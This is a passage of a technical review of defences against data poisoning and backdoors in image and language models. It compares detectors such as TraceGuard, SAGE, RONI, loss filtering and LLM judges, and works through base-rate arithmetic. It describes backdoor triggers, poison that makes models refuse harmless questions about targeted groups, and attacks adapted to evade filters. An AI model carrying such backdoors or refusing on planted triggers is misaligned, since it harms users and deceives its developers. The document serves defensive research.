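The researchers also scanned the dataset without planting anything in it and looked at the highest-scoring pictures. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had served in place of deleted photographs. The original captions were still attached, so a model would have learned to associate the placeholder with many unrelated things. This helps explain why discarding 10% of the data did so little harm.

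They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption, and suspected that these had created a backdoor by accident. They reconstructed a cake-like pattern from their own model and from a popular public model. Adding it to unrelated pictures made their model classify them as the cake 92% of the time, and the public model 99% of the time. This isn't conclusive, because a pattern optimised to fool a model can sometimes succeed without a backdoor, but the resemblance to the cakes makes their explanation plausible. Nobody seems to have planted the cakes deliberately, but a developer would probably want to remove most of the copies anyway.

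### TraceGuard

Training a model on suspect data just to obtain representations is expensive. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) instead uses ready-made encoders, which are models already trained to turn pictures and text into representations. The method also works on pairs of pictures and text.

TraceGuard computes six features of every image-caption pair. Two measure whether pairs that are similar in one medium are also similar in the other. For example, it finds the ten pictures most similar to a photograph of a lake and compares their captions with the photograph's caption. If the neighbours' captions are about water and the photograph's is about bananas, the pair gets low support. The other features include how often a phrase recurs across the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. The deletion test resembles ONION but measures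 agreement with similar examples instead of perplexity.

Clean examples can also have extreme values on any one of these features, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many place an example in their top 10%. It forms a suspicious set from examples with high counts, then refines the set using phrases that are common inside it and rare outside. This can add poisoned examples that ranked too low and release clean ones that don't share these phrases. On one attack, refinement raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

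Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. Li and colleagues also tested Huang and colleagues' detector, which caught an average of 7.4% of the poisoned examples. It caught 4.8% in an attack triggered by a small patch, although Huang and colleagues had reported near-perfect detection of such attacks. The difference may arise because Huang and colleagues took their representations from a model that had learned the backdoor, while in TraceGuard's setting nobody has trained on the data yet.

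High recall did not always stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 93% before filtering. In a control run, removing all the poison cut the success rate to below 2%. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of poison left mattered more than the percentage removed.

The method also discards clean data. It removed 5% to 10% of the captioned pictures in clean collections from a single source, and 20% of those in a clean mixture of four sources in equal parts. It removed 41.4% of the Conceptual Captions examples in the mixture, compared with 5% when that set was tested on its own. One of the more carefully assembled sets lost only 5.7% of its examples in the mixture. Mixing sources, as developers do to build most large corpora, can therefore make data from one of them look anomalous.

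Detection was also unstable. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found every example poisoned by the BadCLIP++ attack. When the researchers resampled the data to vary the poisoning rate, it found none of this poison at any of the four rates tested between 0% and 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. Switching to a different ready-made encoder reduced recall on the same attack from 100% to 1%. On another attack, TraceGuard found none of the poison with one encoder and 99.6% with another. A developer who doesn't know what is in the data can't tell in advance which encoder will work.

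### Starting from a few verified examples

Some defences require a person to confirm that part of the data is clean first. Earlier ones needed between 100 and 10,000 such examples. Han and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fragile, citing experiments by Zeng and colleagues, who developed a tool called Meta-Sift. In those experiments, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures that had correct labels and only subtle changes. A single poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than guessing.

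Han and colleagues' own method, SAGE, published in October 2026, needs only 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are confirmed poison. A network trained on a separate set of pictures supplies the representations. SAGE then estimates the probability that a new picture x is poisoned by taking a weighted average over the verified examples:

P(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

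Here, sim(x, j) is the similarity between x and verified example j, gⱼ is 1 if that example is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ determines how strongly the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes any picture with an estimate of at least 0.5.

SAGE removes a picture x only if it is noticeably closer to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones, because there are ten times as many clean examples. If x is equally similar to all 20 clean examples and equally similar to both poisoned ones, its similarity to the poisoned examples must exceed its similarity to the clean ones by at least (ln 10)/τ, which is about 0.12 when τ is 20.

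The researchers tested SAGE against three attacks that use subtly altered pictures, with correct labels and no trigger, to make a model misclassify one particular picture. In each test, 500 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed 770 to 1,000 pictures in total. Of the removed pictures, 35% to 51% were clean, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.5% to 1% of all clean pictures. After the removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Scanning the dataset took four minutes.

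For comparison, the researchers ranked the pictures with Meta-Sift and discarded the 1,000 that looked least clean. This removed an average of 24 to 105 of the 500 poisoned pictures. The comparison favours SAGE, because Meta-Sift receives no confirmed poison and is meant to select a small clean subset, not to find every poisoned example. Han and colleagues also cite Zeng and colleagues' finding that several common outlier criteria isolated clean data less well than random selection under at least one attack.

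SAGE did less well in other tests. On a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, it found about half of the poison. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it only reduced success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. When its clean examples came from random classes instead of two from each class, it discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, up from about 200.

SAGE's main limitation is that someone must already have found two poisoned examples. This makes it a poor first check on a new dataset but a good tool for investigating an incident. If a contractor turns out to have submitted two poisoned pictures, SAGE could help find the rest.

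### What a web-text corpus lacks

These methods need different things, and a corpus of web text can't supply all of them.

| Method | Class labels | Model | Estimate of poisoned share | Verified examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | No | Any language model | No | No |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Trained on the suspect data | No | No |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Trained on the suspect data | Yes | No |
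| SPECTRE | Yes | Trained on the suspect data | Yes | No |
| Isolation forest and density tests | No | Trained on the suspect data | No, but the developer must choose how much to remove | No |
| TraceGuard | No, but needs pictures paired with text | Ready-made encoders | No | No |
| SAGE | For choosing the clean examples | Trained on other data | No | Yes, including poison |

Class labels help outlier tests because an attack on a classifier usually puts all its poison in one class, where it makes up a larger share of the data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes testing each label separately for models that process program code. Web text has no class labels. A developer could sort web pages by topic and test each topic separately, but an attacker could spread the poison across topics, for example by posting comments that promote a printer under articles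 on any subject.

Nobody knows what share of a web crawl is poisoned either, and nobody has verified a representative sample of one. A developer can confirm that a few hundred pages are harmless, but those pages won't cover the variety of the web, and SAGE's results with badly chosen clean examples suggest that gaps in coverage lead to many false alarms. The developer can at least get a model, either by using a ready-made text encoder or by training a small model on a sample of the corpus. Training a small model is affordable, but it might not learn a backdoor that a larger one would.

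The size of the corpus is a further problem for spectral methods. Suppose clean data has a variance of 1 in some direction, and a poisoned share ε of the data is shifted by Δ standard deviations in that direction. The variance becomes roughly

1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

If 1% of documents are poisoned and shifted by 10 standard deviations, the variance roughly doubles, which is easy to detect. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If their share of the documents was similar, the same shift would raise the variance by only 0.016%, and ordinary differences between web pages would hide it. A fixed number of poisoned documents therefore affects these statistics less as the corpus grows.

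Density tests compare an example with its neighbours, so they avoid this problem and can work when poison is very rare. But they would flag every obscure dialect and unusual format on the web, and none of the experiments above tested them on a pretraining corpus of ordinary text. Fine-tuning sets are more promising because they are small enough to scan in full and their poisoned share can be much higher. Researchers have tried anomaly detectors on crowdsourced fine-tuning sets.

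### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows how a test works can try to make poison that passes it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks that evaded common anomaly detectors, including those based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular vectors. By adding 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. A test may therefore have much higher recall against published attacks than against an attacker who has studied the test.

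Koh and colleagues' results also show why the tests are worth running. Many earlier attacks took no account of defences and failed once the detectors were in place. A simple test therefore stops careless attackers and forces the rest to work harder. Both of those figures measure damage to a classifier's overall accuracy, which takes a lot of poison. Three per cent of the 3.15 billion documents in Dolma 3 would be about 95 million. Backdoors may need only a few hundred documents, so a developer worried about them can take little comfort from this.

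Li and colleagues propose that a detector measure something the attack needs in order to work, so that hiding it weakens the attack. Poison has to push a model repeatedly in the same direction, and TraceGuard's features are meant to pick up traces of that repetition. The researchers tested the idea by adapting three attacks with full knowledge of the method. For two of them, every change that substantially reduced detection also reduced the attack's success to less than 10%, even without a filter. For the third, one adapted version cut recall from 100% to 13% while the attack remained about as strong as before. A developer therefore can't rely on evasion to weaken an attack.

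An attacker who posts poisoned data on the web usually can't see the developer's test results. The developer can make it harder for attackers to adapt by keeping its choice of encoder and thresholds private and by using several unrelated tests. These measures help less against an employee or contractor who can learn what the developer checks.

### Planted triggers and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from an ordinary learned feature. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model tended to classify anything with a hat as a cat. Yet each altered photograph showed a correctly labelled cat in a hat, and the dataset might have included such pictures anyway.

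Some triggers occur in training data without an attacker planting them. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so many features of the "tennis ball" class depend on the ball that adding one to another picture can make a model classify it as "tennis ball". Antlers have a similar effect for deer in CIFAR-10. A test that flags the planted hats may therefore flag the antlers too.

Every defence must therefore assume something, and the assumption determines how it fails. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that poisoned and clean examples are separate in a model's representations. Other defences assume that a trigger is small, or that poison lowers accuracy on clean examples. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as the effect of adding one more example with the feature. If g(k) is the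 model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on k others that have it, then the strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

It is harder for an attacker to violate the assumption that the planted backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, because a backdoor only works if the poisoned examples change the model's behaviour a great deal. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and the developer would have good reason to find it first.

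In the eight CIFAR-10 experiments, removing the examples that this method scored highest brought accuracy on triggered pictures to between 83% and 85% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two or three percentage points. Each experiment required training 100,000 models on random parts of the dataset, which nobody could do with a large language model. The method also failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. Each model was trained on half of the dataset, which already contained enough poison to teach the backdoor fully, so one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training each model on 30% of the data instead, but they already knew what poison they were looking for.

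Their argument also suggests that a developer doesn't always need to know whether anyone planted a feature. The 798 birthday cakes caused unwanted behavior in a model, and removing the extra copies makes sense whether they were an accident or an attack. But some strong features are valuable. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a few pictures of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so a filter that removes strong features could also remove the examples a model needs to learn rare cases. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that a contributor meant harm.

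Web text is full of natural triggers, phrases that change a model's behaviour although nobody planted them. A model given "once upon a time" will start telling a fairy tale, and one given "Dear Sir or Madam" will write formally. Even if a test found every such phrase, a person would still have to decide which of the resulting behaviours the developer wants.

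## Trial training and review by a language model

Outlier tests can flag harmless data and miss poisoned data that looks ordinary. Trial training measures how the data affects a model, and review by a language model checks the content of each document, so neither method depends on the data looking unusual.

### Reject On Negative Impact

An early form of trial training comes from spam filtering. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled emails which words tend to appear in spam, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They trained it on spam full of ordinary words, so it treated legitimate emails containing those words as spam. When attack emails made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

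Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests one new email at a time. The program draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from those it already has. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then counts how many more of the 50 test emails the second filter gets wrong. It repeats this five times with fresh draws and averages the results. If the new email makes the filter significantly worse, the program leaves it out of the training data.

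The researchers tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven kinds of attack email, 15 times each. Every attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values catches every attack email and flags no ordinary spam. With only 120 ordinary emails, though, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 2.5%. The attack emails were also conspicuous. In one version of the attack, they made up 2% of the messages but contained about seven times as many tokens as the entire original dataset.

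RONI failed against a second attack, which aimed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues explain that the attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the harm may not show up in tests on existing emails.

Backdoors in language models pass for much the same reason. Suppose a developer is considering two batches of 500 gardening questions and answers for a fine-tuning set. In batch A, someone has scrambled the answers. Batch B contains good answers, plus some that teach the model to switch to German when a question mentions a "purple teapot". The developer fine-tunes a model five times on different samples of approved data, then repeats each run with batch A added and again with batch B added. The accuracy on held-out questions might look like this:

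| Trial | Neither batch | With batch A | With batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 76% | 81% |
| 2 | 79% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 74% | 79% |
| 4 | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | 78% | 73% | 78% |
| Mean | 80% | 75% | 80% |

If D is the new batch and Tᵢ is the approved data in trial i, the impact of the batch is

impact(D) = (1/5) × Σ [accuracy(Tᵢ + D) − accuracy(Tᵢ)]

The impact is −5 points for batch A and 0 for batch B. A developer who rejects any batch that lowers accuracy by more than 2 points would reject batch A, which contains the scrambled answers, and accept batch B, which contains the backdoor. None of the held-out questions mentions a purple teapot, so the backdoored model answers them normally. Even if one question in 1,000 did mention it, the backdoor could lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points, much less than the ordinary variation between trials.

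Real poisoned models can look just as normal. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned fine-tuning data so that models would refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic or from a chosen group of users. On a standard test of helpfulness, the poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones or better, and they refused only about 2% of questions on other topics.

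RONI can also reject good data. A batch about tropical plants might slightly lower accuracy on a test about English gardens, even though it teaches the model useful things the test doesn't measure. RONI also takes more training than the source-by-source test of Baracaldo and colleagues. Testing 40 contractors' batches with five trials each would take 205 short training runs, including five without any new batch.

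### Removing examples with high loss

A model's loss on an example is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, so text the model predicts badly has high loss. According to Al Mamun and colleagues, Wan and colleagues suggested discarding examples with high loss during training because they expected a model to learn its ordinary task much faster than it learns the poison.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested loss-based filtering on data they had poisoned themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-7B, an older open model, for six passes over 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned. Discarding the 50% of examples with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned ones, about as many as discarding half of the data at random. The filter removed about 48 poisoned examples and 4,952 clean ones. About 52 of the remaining 5,000 were poisoned, so the poisoned share rose from 1% to 1.04%.

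The researchers suspect that the filter failed because the model had already learned to refuse some requests, so examples that taught it to refuse a few more were easy to learn and did not have especially high loss. A loss filter should do better against random gibberish, which a model can learn to predict only by memorising it, but an ordinary perplexity filter would probably catch gibberish without any training on the suspect data.

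A related proposal is to discard the examples that a model forgets most after further fine-tuning. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that this would not work on their poison either, because the model was slow to forget it. After 150 passes over 1,000 examples about cricket, poisoned models still refused 19% to 27% of questions on the targeted topics.

Loss filtering also requires the developer to train twice. The first model learns from the poison while the developer measures its loss, so the developer has to discard that model and train another from a clean starting point on the remaining examples. This might be acceptable for a fine-tuning run that takes an afternoon, but not for a pretraining run that takes months.

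### Estimating an example's influence

Influence estimates aim to answer the same question as RONI without retraining the model for every example. They use gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that describes how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training on example z moves the parameters a small step, of size η, against its gradient g(z). If g(t) is the gradient for a test question t, the loss on the test question changes by approximately

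−η × g(t) · g(z)

For a model with two parameters, suppose the gradients are g(z) = (2, −1) and g(t) = (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, training on z would raise the loss on the test question by about 0.1, making the model worse at answering it. More elaborate versions of this method add up these effects over several stages of training or account for how the gradients change.

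Real models have billions of parameters, so their gradients are large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the gradients of 10,000 examples would take up 140 terabytes. Developers can compress the gradients or use only some of the parameters, but this makes the estimates less accurate.

Influence estimates also depend on the choice of test questions. If the test questions are all ordinary gardening questions, the purple teapot examples will seem harmless. The estimates are much more useful after an incident. Once a user reports a question that makes the model switch to German, the developer can use it as the test question and look for the training examples that contributed most to the German answer. The feature-strength method of Khaddaj and colleagues works without a known bad answer, but it takes far too many training runs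 to use on a large language model.

### Testing a trial model's behaviour

A small trial model takes relatively little computation to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models ranging from 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. By this rule, the smallest model took about 1/470 of the computation of the largest.

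A trial on a small random sample would probably miss a backdoor that depends on a few hundred documents. If someone planted 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a random sample of 12 billion tokens would contain about 12 of them. In the experiments, even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. Training the small model on the whole corpus would include all 250 and still take only about 1/22 of the computation of the full run. If the developer already suspects one source, training on all the data from that source makes more sense, because a small set can then contain all of its poison.

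The effect of poison sometimes depends on its share of the data rather than on the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poison of this kind for fine-tuning data, which none of the dataset-level defences tested removed consistently. A random sample has about the same poisoned share as the full set, so it is a fairer test for this kind of poison than for one that depends on the number of examples.

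One useful test is to ask the trial model pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. Al Mamun and colleagues used this method to measure the effect of their poison on ChatDoctor, a medical chatbot. They asked it 100 medical questions from patients described as South Asian, the group their poison targeted, and the same 100 questions from patients of other ethnicities. With 1% of the data poisoned, the chatbot refused 23% of the questions from South Asian patients and very few of the others. A developer could run the same test for many groups, political parties and companies. Detecting weaker effects takes more questions. If a model had a 1% chance of refusing each targeted question, a test with 100 of them would produce no refusals about 37% of the time.

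To look for triggers, the developer can collect phrases that are common in the suspect batch but rare elsewhere, add each one to neutral questions, and check whether the answers change. Testing 10,000 phrases on 20 questions each requires 200,000 answers, which is manageable with a small model. This would find the purple teapot trigger but miss any trigger not on the list.

Some poison causes behaviour that few developers would think to test for. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that makes a model more likely to repeat questions that other people contributed to its training data. To detect it, a developer would have to check the trial model for leaked questions and compare it with a model trained without the suspect examples, because unpoisoned models leak some questions too.

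Another option is to inspect the trial model's internals. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, a detector that examines the weights added to a model during fine-tuning. It classified all ten of their poisoned sets of weights as benign, although its training data included other examples of the same attack and it correctly flagged weights poisoned in other ways. Detectors based on patterns of activity inside the model also did poorly on the refusal attack, with an accuracy of only 5% to 13%, compared with at least 98% on two older attacks.

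### Whether the results carry over to a larger model

A trial model that misbehaves is good evidence that something is wrong with the data, but one that behaves normally is weaker evidence that a larger model would also behave normally. An amount of poison that clearly shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model barely affected their smallest, so a developer who tried only the smallest might have dismissed the effect as noise. For Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, results in small models were a much better guide to results in larger ones.

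Even models of similar size can react very differently to poisoned data. Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned examples to two fine-tuning sets and measured the share of the other contributors' questions that each model repeated almost word for word.

| Fine-tuning set | Model | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.84% | 6.48% |
| OpenMathInstruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.31% | 2.77% |
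| AceReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.19% | 1.28% |
| AceReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.90% | 6.07% |

The first poisoned set would have seemed nearly harmless in a trial with Llama, as would the second in a trial with Qwen. In each case, the other model leaked more than three times as many questions as it did without poison. The safest choice for a trial is probably a smaller version of the model the developer plans to train, with the same architecture and starting data, but these experiments don't show how reliable that would be.

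### Asking a language model to review documents

A language model that screens documents is often called a judge. The developer writes an instruction that describes what to look for, such as false claims, hidden commands or answers that don't match their questions. The judge receives this instruction with each document and returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score.

If the judge gives a score, the developer also has to choose a threshold. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 documents from 0 to 10 for suspiciousness, and the developer knows that 20 are poisoned. Flagging everything that scores 8 or more might catch 9 of the poisoned documents and 12 clean ones, for a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. Lowering the threshold to 5 might raise recall to 80% but flag 110 clean documents, a false positive rate of 11.2%. The developer needs known examples to choose the threshold, and a threshold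 that works for one kind of poison may not work for another.

The cost of review depends mainly on how much text the judge reads. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the instruction adds 500, reviewing a million documents means processing 1.5 billion tokens. This would cost $300 at a price of $0.20 per million tokens, or $3,000 at $2. At these rates, reviewing all 3.15 billion documents in Dolma 3 would cost about $945,000 or $9.45 million.

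Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation of training it on that token. A judge as large as the model in training, reading the same documents at the same length, would therefore add about a third to the computation of a single training pass. A judge a tenth of the size would add about 3% but would probably miss more poisoned documents.

The document can also contain text meant to influence the verdict, such as an instruction to approve it. Furukawa and Oprea therefore instructed the judge in their study to treat each example as untrusted and ignore any instructions inside it. This helps, but the model may still fail to do so.

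### A test on crowdsourced data

Furukawa and Oprea tested their judge and three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on a mixture of 5,040 clean maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. The detectors learn representations of text and flag whatever is unusual. After removing duplicates, they ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. They set each detector to flag 2% of the examples to match the poisoned share, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

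The judge read each instruction together with its response. It had to check that the pair suited a maths and coding assistant, that the response addressed the instruction, and that the pair contained nothing unsafe, private or intended to bypass safeguards. It was to answer NO if a pair clearly failed any of these checks. It gave no score, so there was no threshold to adjust.

| Method | Text examined | Precision | Recall |
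|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| CVDD | Both | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| DATE | Instructions | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Model judge | Both | 1.7% | 4.1% |

The other five combinations of detector and text found no poison. The judge did no better than chance. About 1.9% of the examples were poisoned, so flagging at random would have given a precision of about 1.9%, slightly higher than the judge's. The judge's results imply that it flagged about 4.6% of the clean examples and 4.1% of the poisoned ones.

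DATE's recall of 40% probably means very little. With a 2% cutoff, it would have flagged about 100 instructions, and at 2% precision only about two of them were poisoned. If those two were 40% of the total, only about five distinct poisoned instructions were left after the researchers removed duplicates.

CVDD did much better than chance on the responses, but it would still have left about 60 poisoned examples in the data, probably enough for the attack to work. In a separate test with 50 poisoned examples and no filtering, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-14B repeated almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

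The judge probably failed because it reviewed examples one at a time. On its own, each poisoned example resembled an ordinary, relevant pair with no harmful content. A judge that compared many examples from the same contributor might detect a pattern, but the study didn't test one.

A change to the training method helped more than most of the filters. When Furukawa and Oprea trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict only the responses, not the instructions, the poisoned model's leakage on OpenMathInstruct fell from 6.48% to 1.70%, compared with 1.19% for an unpoisoned model trained the same way. The improvement was smaller for questions that the model paraphrased.

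### How well judges agree with people

The judge in that study wasn't instructed to find mistakes and was allowed to keep incorrect solutions that were reasonable attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether six models could find mistakes in the 322 Poison Fountain documents that people had checked. They gave the models the same definitions and examples as the human annotators and asked about four kinds of defect.

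They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best model, Kimi-K2, agreed with the human majority on 80% of documents. It labelled 59.6% of the documents defective, while the human annotators labelled 68.0% defective. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320, or about 53.5%, of documents. Kimi-K2's kappa is (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or about 0.57.

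The worst model had a kappa of 0.16. The three human annotators reached 0.92 with one another, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kimi-K2's results imply that it flagged about 79% of the defective documents and 18% of the sound ones. That false positive rate would be a serious problem in a crawl where nearly every document is clean.

Three models estimated the share of defective documents about as well as people did, but they flagged different documents. One, GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 64.6% of documents as defective, close to the human figure, but its kappa was only 0.48. A judge can therefore be useful for estimating how much of a source is defective but not reliable enough to decide which documents to remove.

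The models did better on defects they could recognise from a short passage, such as a false fact or a call to a software function that doesn't exist. They more often missed broken logic and incorrect uses of real functions, which they could recognise only by reading the whole document. Missing broken logic is a major weakness because it was the most common defect in both text and code.

The test covered five open-weight models and one small commercial model, not the strongest systems available in late 2026. Those stronger systems would probably agree with people more often, but they cost more per token, so it may make sense to use them for a few thousand suspicious documents and a cheaper model for the rest.

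### Looking up medical claims

A developer can also compare claims with a trusted reference instead of relying on a model's judgement. Alber and colleagues did this for medical claims in a 2025 study, summarised in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) on AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient safety network. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Poisoning 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers by 4.8%, while performance on standard language benchmarks stayed the same, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

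Their defence checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. For example, if a model recommends a malaria drug for a broken wrist and the graph doesn't link the drug to that injury, the checker can flag the answer. The review reports a recall of 91.9% and a precision of about 80%.

These results are far better than those of the model judges above, but the checker screens the model's answers rather than its training data. It can stop a harmful answer from reaching a patient, but the model remains poisoned. A developer could try the same lookup on medical documents before training. The lookup would then have to handle patient anecdotes, outdated advice and articles that quote false claims to correct them. It could also flag new discoveries that are not yet in the graph, so the developer would need to measure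 its error rates again on documents.

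## What the error rates mean for a web-scale corpus

Almost every document in a web crawl is clean, so even a check that rarely makes mistakes can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. How much this matters depends on what the developer does with flagged documents.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the check's recall and f its false positive rate. A random document has a probability of br of being poisoned and flagged, and a probability of (1 − b)f of being clean and flagged. Precision is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

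precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine. Recall mattered much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the 1 in 100,000 rate reduced the share of genuine alarms only from 66% to 58%.

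Poisoned documents can make up a far smaller share of training data than intrusion records did of Axelsson's logs. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, which was enough to backdoor the models in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. A developer screens it with a check that has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, then uses the same check on a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples that also contains 250 poisoned ones. These error rates are illustrative, and most of the checks described so far did much worse on at least some kinds of poison.

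| | Web corpus | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 billion | 50,000 |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned documents flagged | about 248 | about 248 |
| Clean documents flagged | about 10 million | about 498 |
| Precision | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 3 |
| Review time at one minute per flag | 83 person-years | 12 hours |

A flag raises the odds that a document is poisoned by a factor of r/f, which is 99 here. In the fine-tuning set, the odds start at 1 to 199, so a flag raises them to about 1 to 2. In the web corpus, they start at 1 to 4 million, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 40,000.

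*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still have no clear idea what counts as a low false alarm rate. A developer can use the formula to calculate one for a particular corpus. For half of the flags in the web corpus to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about 2.5 in 10 million, or 250 false alarms in a billion documents. Improving recall from 99% to 100% would add only two or three correct flags to the 10 million wrong ones.

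### Investigating a flag or deleting the document

A developer might investigate flagged documents to learn who planted them, what the trigger is and what else came from the same source. This requires reasonable precision. The review would take 83 person-years and would probably fail, because a person who has read thousands of harmless pages in a row is unlikely to recognise the poisoned one. Axelsson cites studies of people who monitor alarms in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggest that most operators no longer trust an alarm system by the time half its warnings are false. He notes that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection.

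Investigation becomes practical when the developer can narrow the search. Suppose a forum's administrators announce that someone has been planting posts there, and the corpus contains 100,000 posts from the forum. If all 250 poisoned documents are among them, the same check flags about 1,250 posts, of which one in five is poisoned. One person could read them in three days. The check's error rates haven't changed, but a larger share of its flags are correct because poisoned documents are 10,000 times as common in the forum as in the whole corpus.

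The other option is to delete every flagged document without reading it. In the web corpus, this removes about 10 million clean documents and leaves two or three poisoned ones, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This discards 40,000 clean documents for each poisoned one, but the total loss is only 1% of the data. The pipeline behind Dolma 3 already discards 79 of every 80 documents for other reasons.

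In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how deleting much more than 1% of the training data affects a model. They wanted to keep the model from learning about biology that someone could misuse, rather than to remove poison. They compiled a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of a corpus of 410 million documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data, repeating a little of the filtered text so that each model trained on the same amount. They observed no loss of abilities unrelated to the filtered topic.

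This is good evidence that a model can do without 8% of its documents. But the deleted documents were mostly about one subject, which the researchers wanted the model to know less about, and their main test of general knowledge left out biology. A poison filter's false positives could fall mostly in a subject the developer wants the model to know well.

If the developer deletes flagged documents unread, it also never learns of an attack, so nobody blocks the source or warns other developers who use it. A reasonable compromise is to remove every flagged document from the corpus but keep a restricted copy. Reviewers can then read a small sample of the copy, starting with groups of documents that resemble each other or come from the same source.

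### Where the false positives fall

A 1% loss would be harmless if spread evenly, but filters tend to make their mistakes on particular kinds of text. The web corpus C4 is an early example. Its creators discarded any page containing a word from a blocklist originally meant to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, or nearly 8%.

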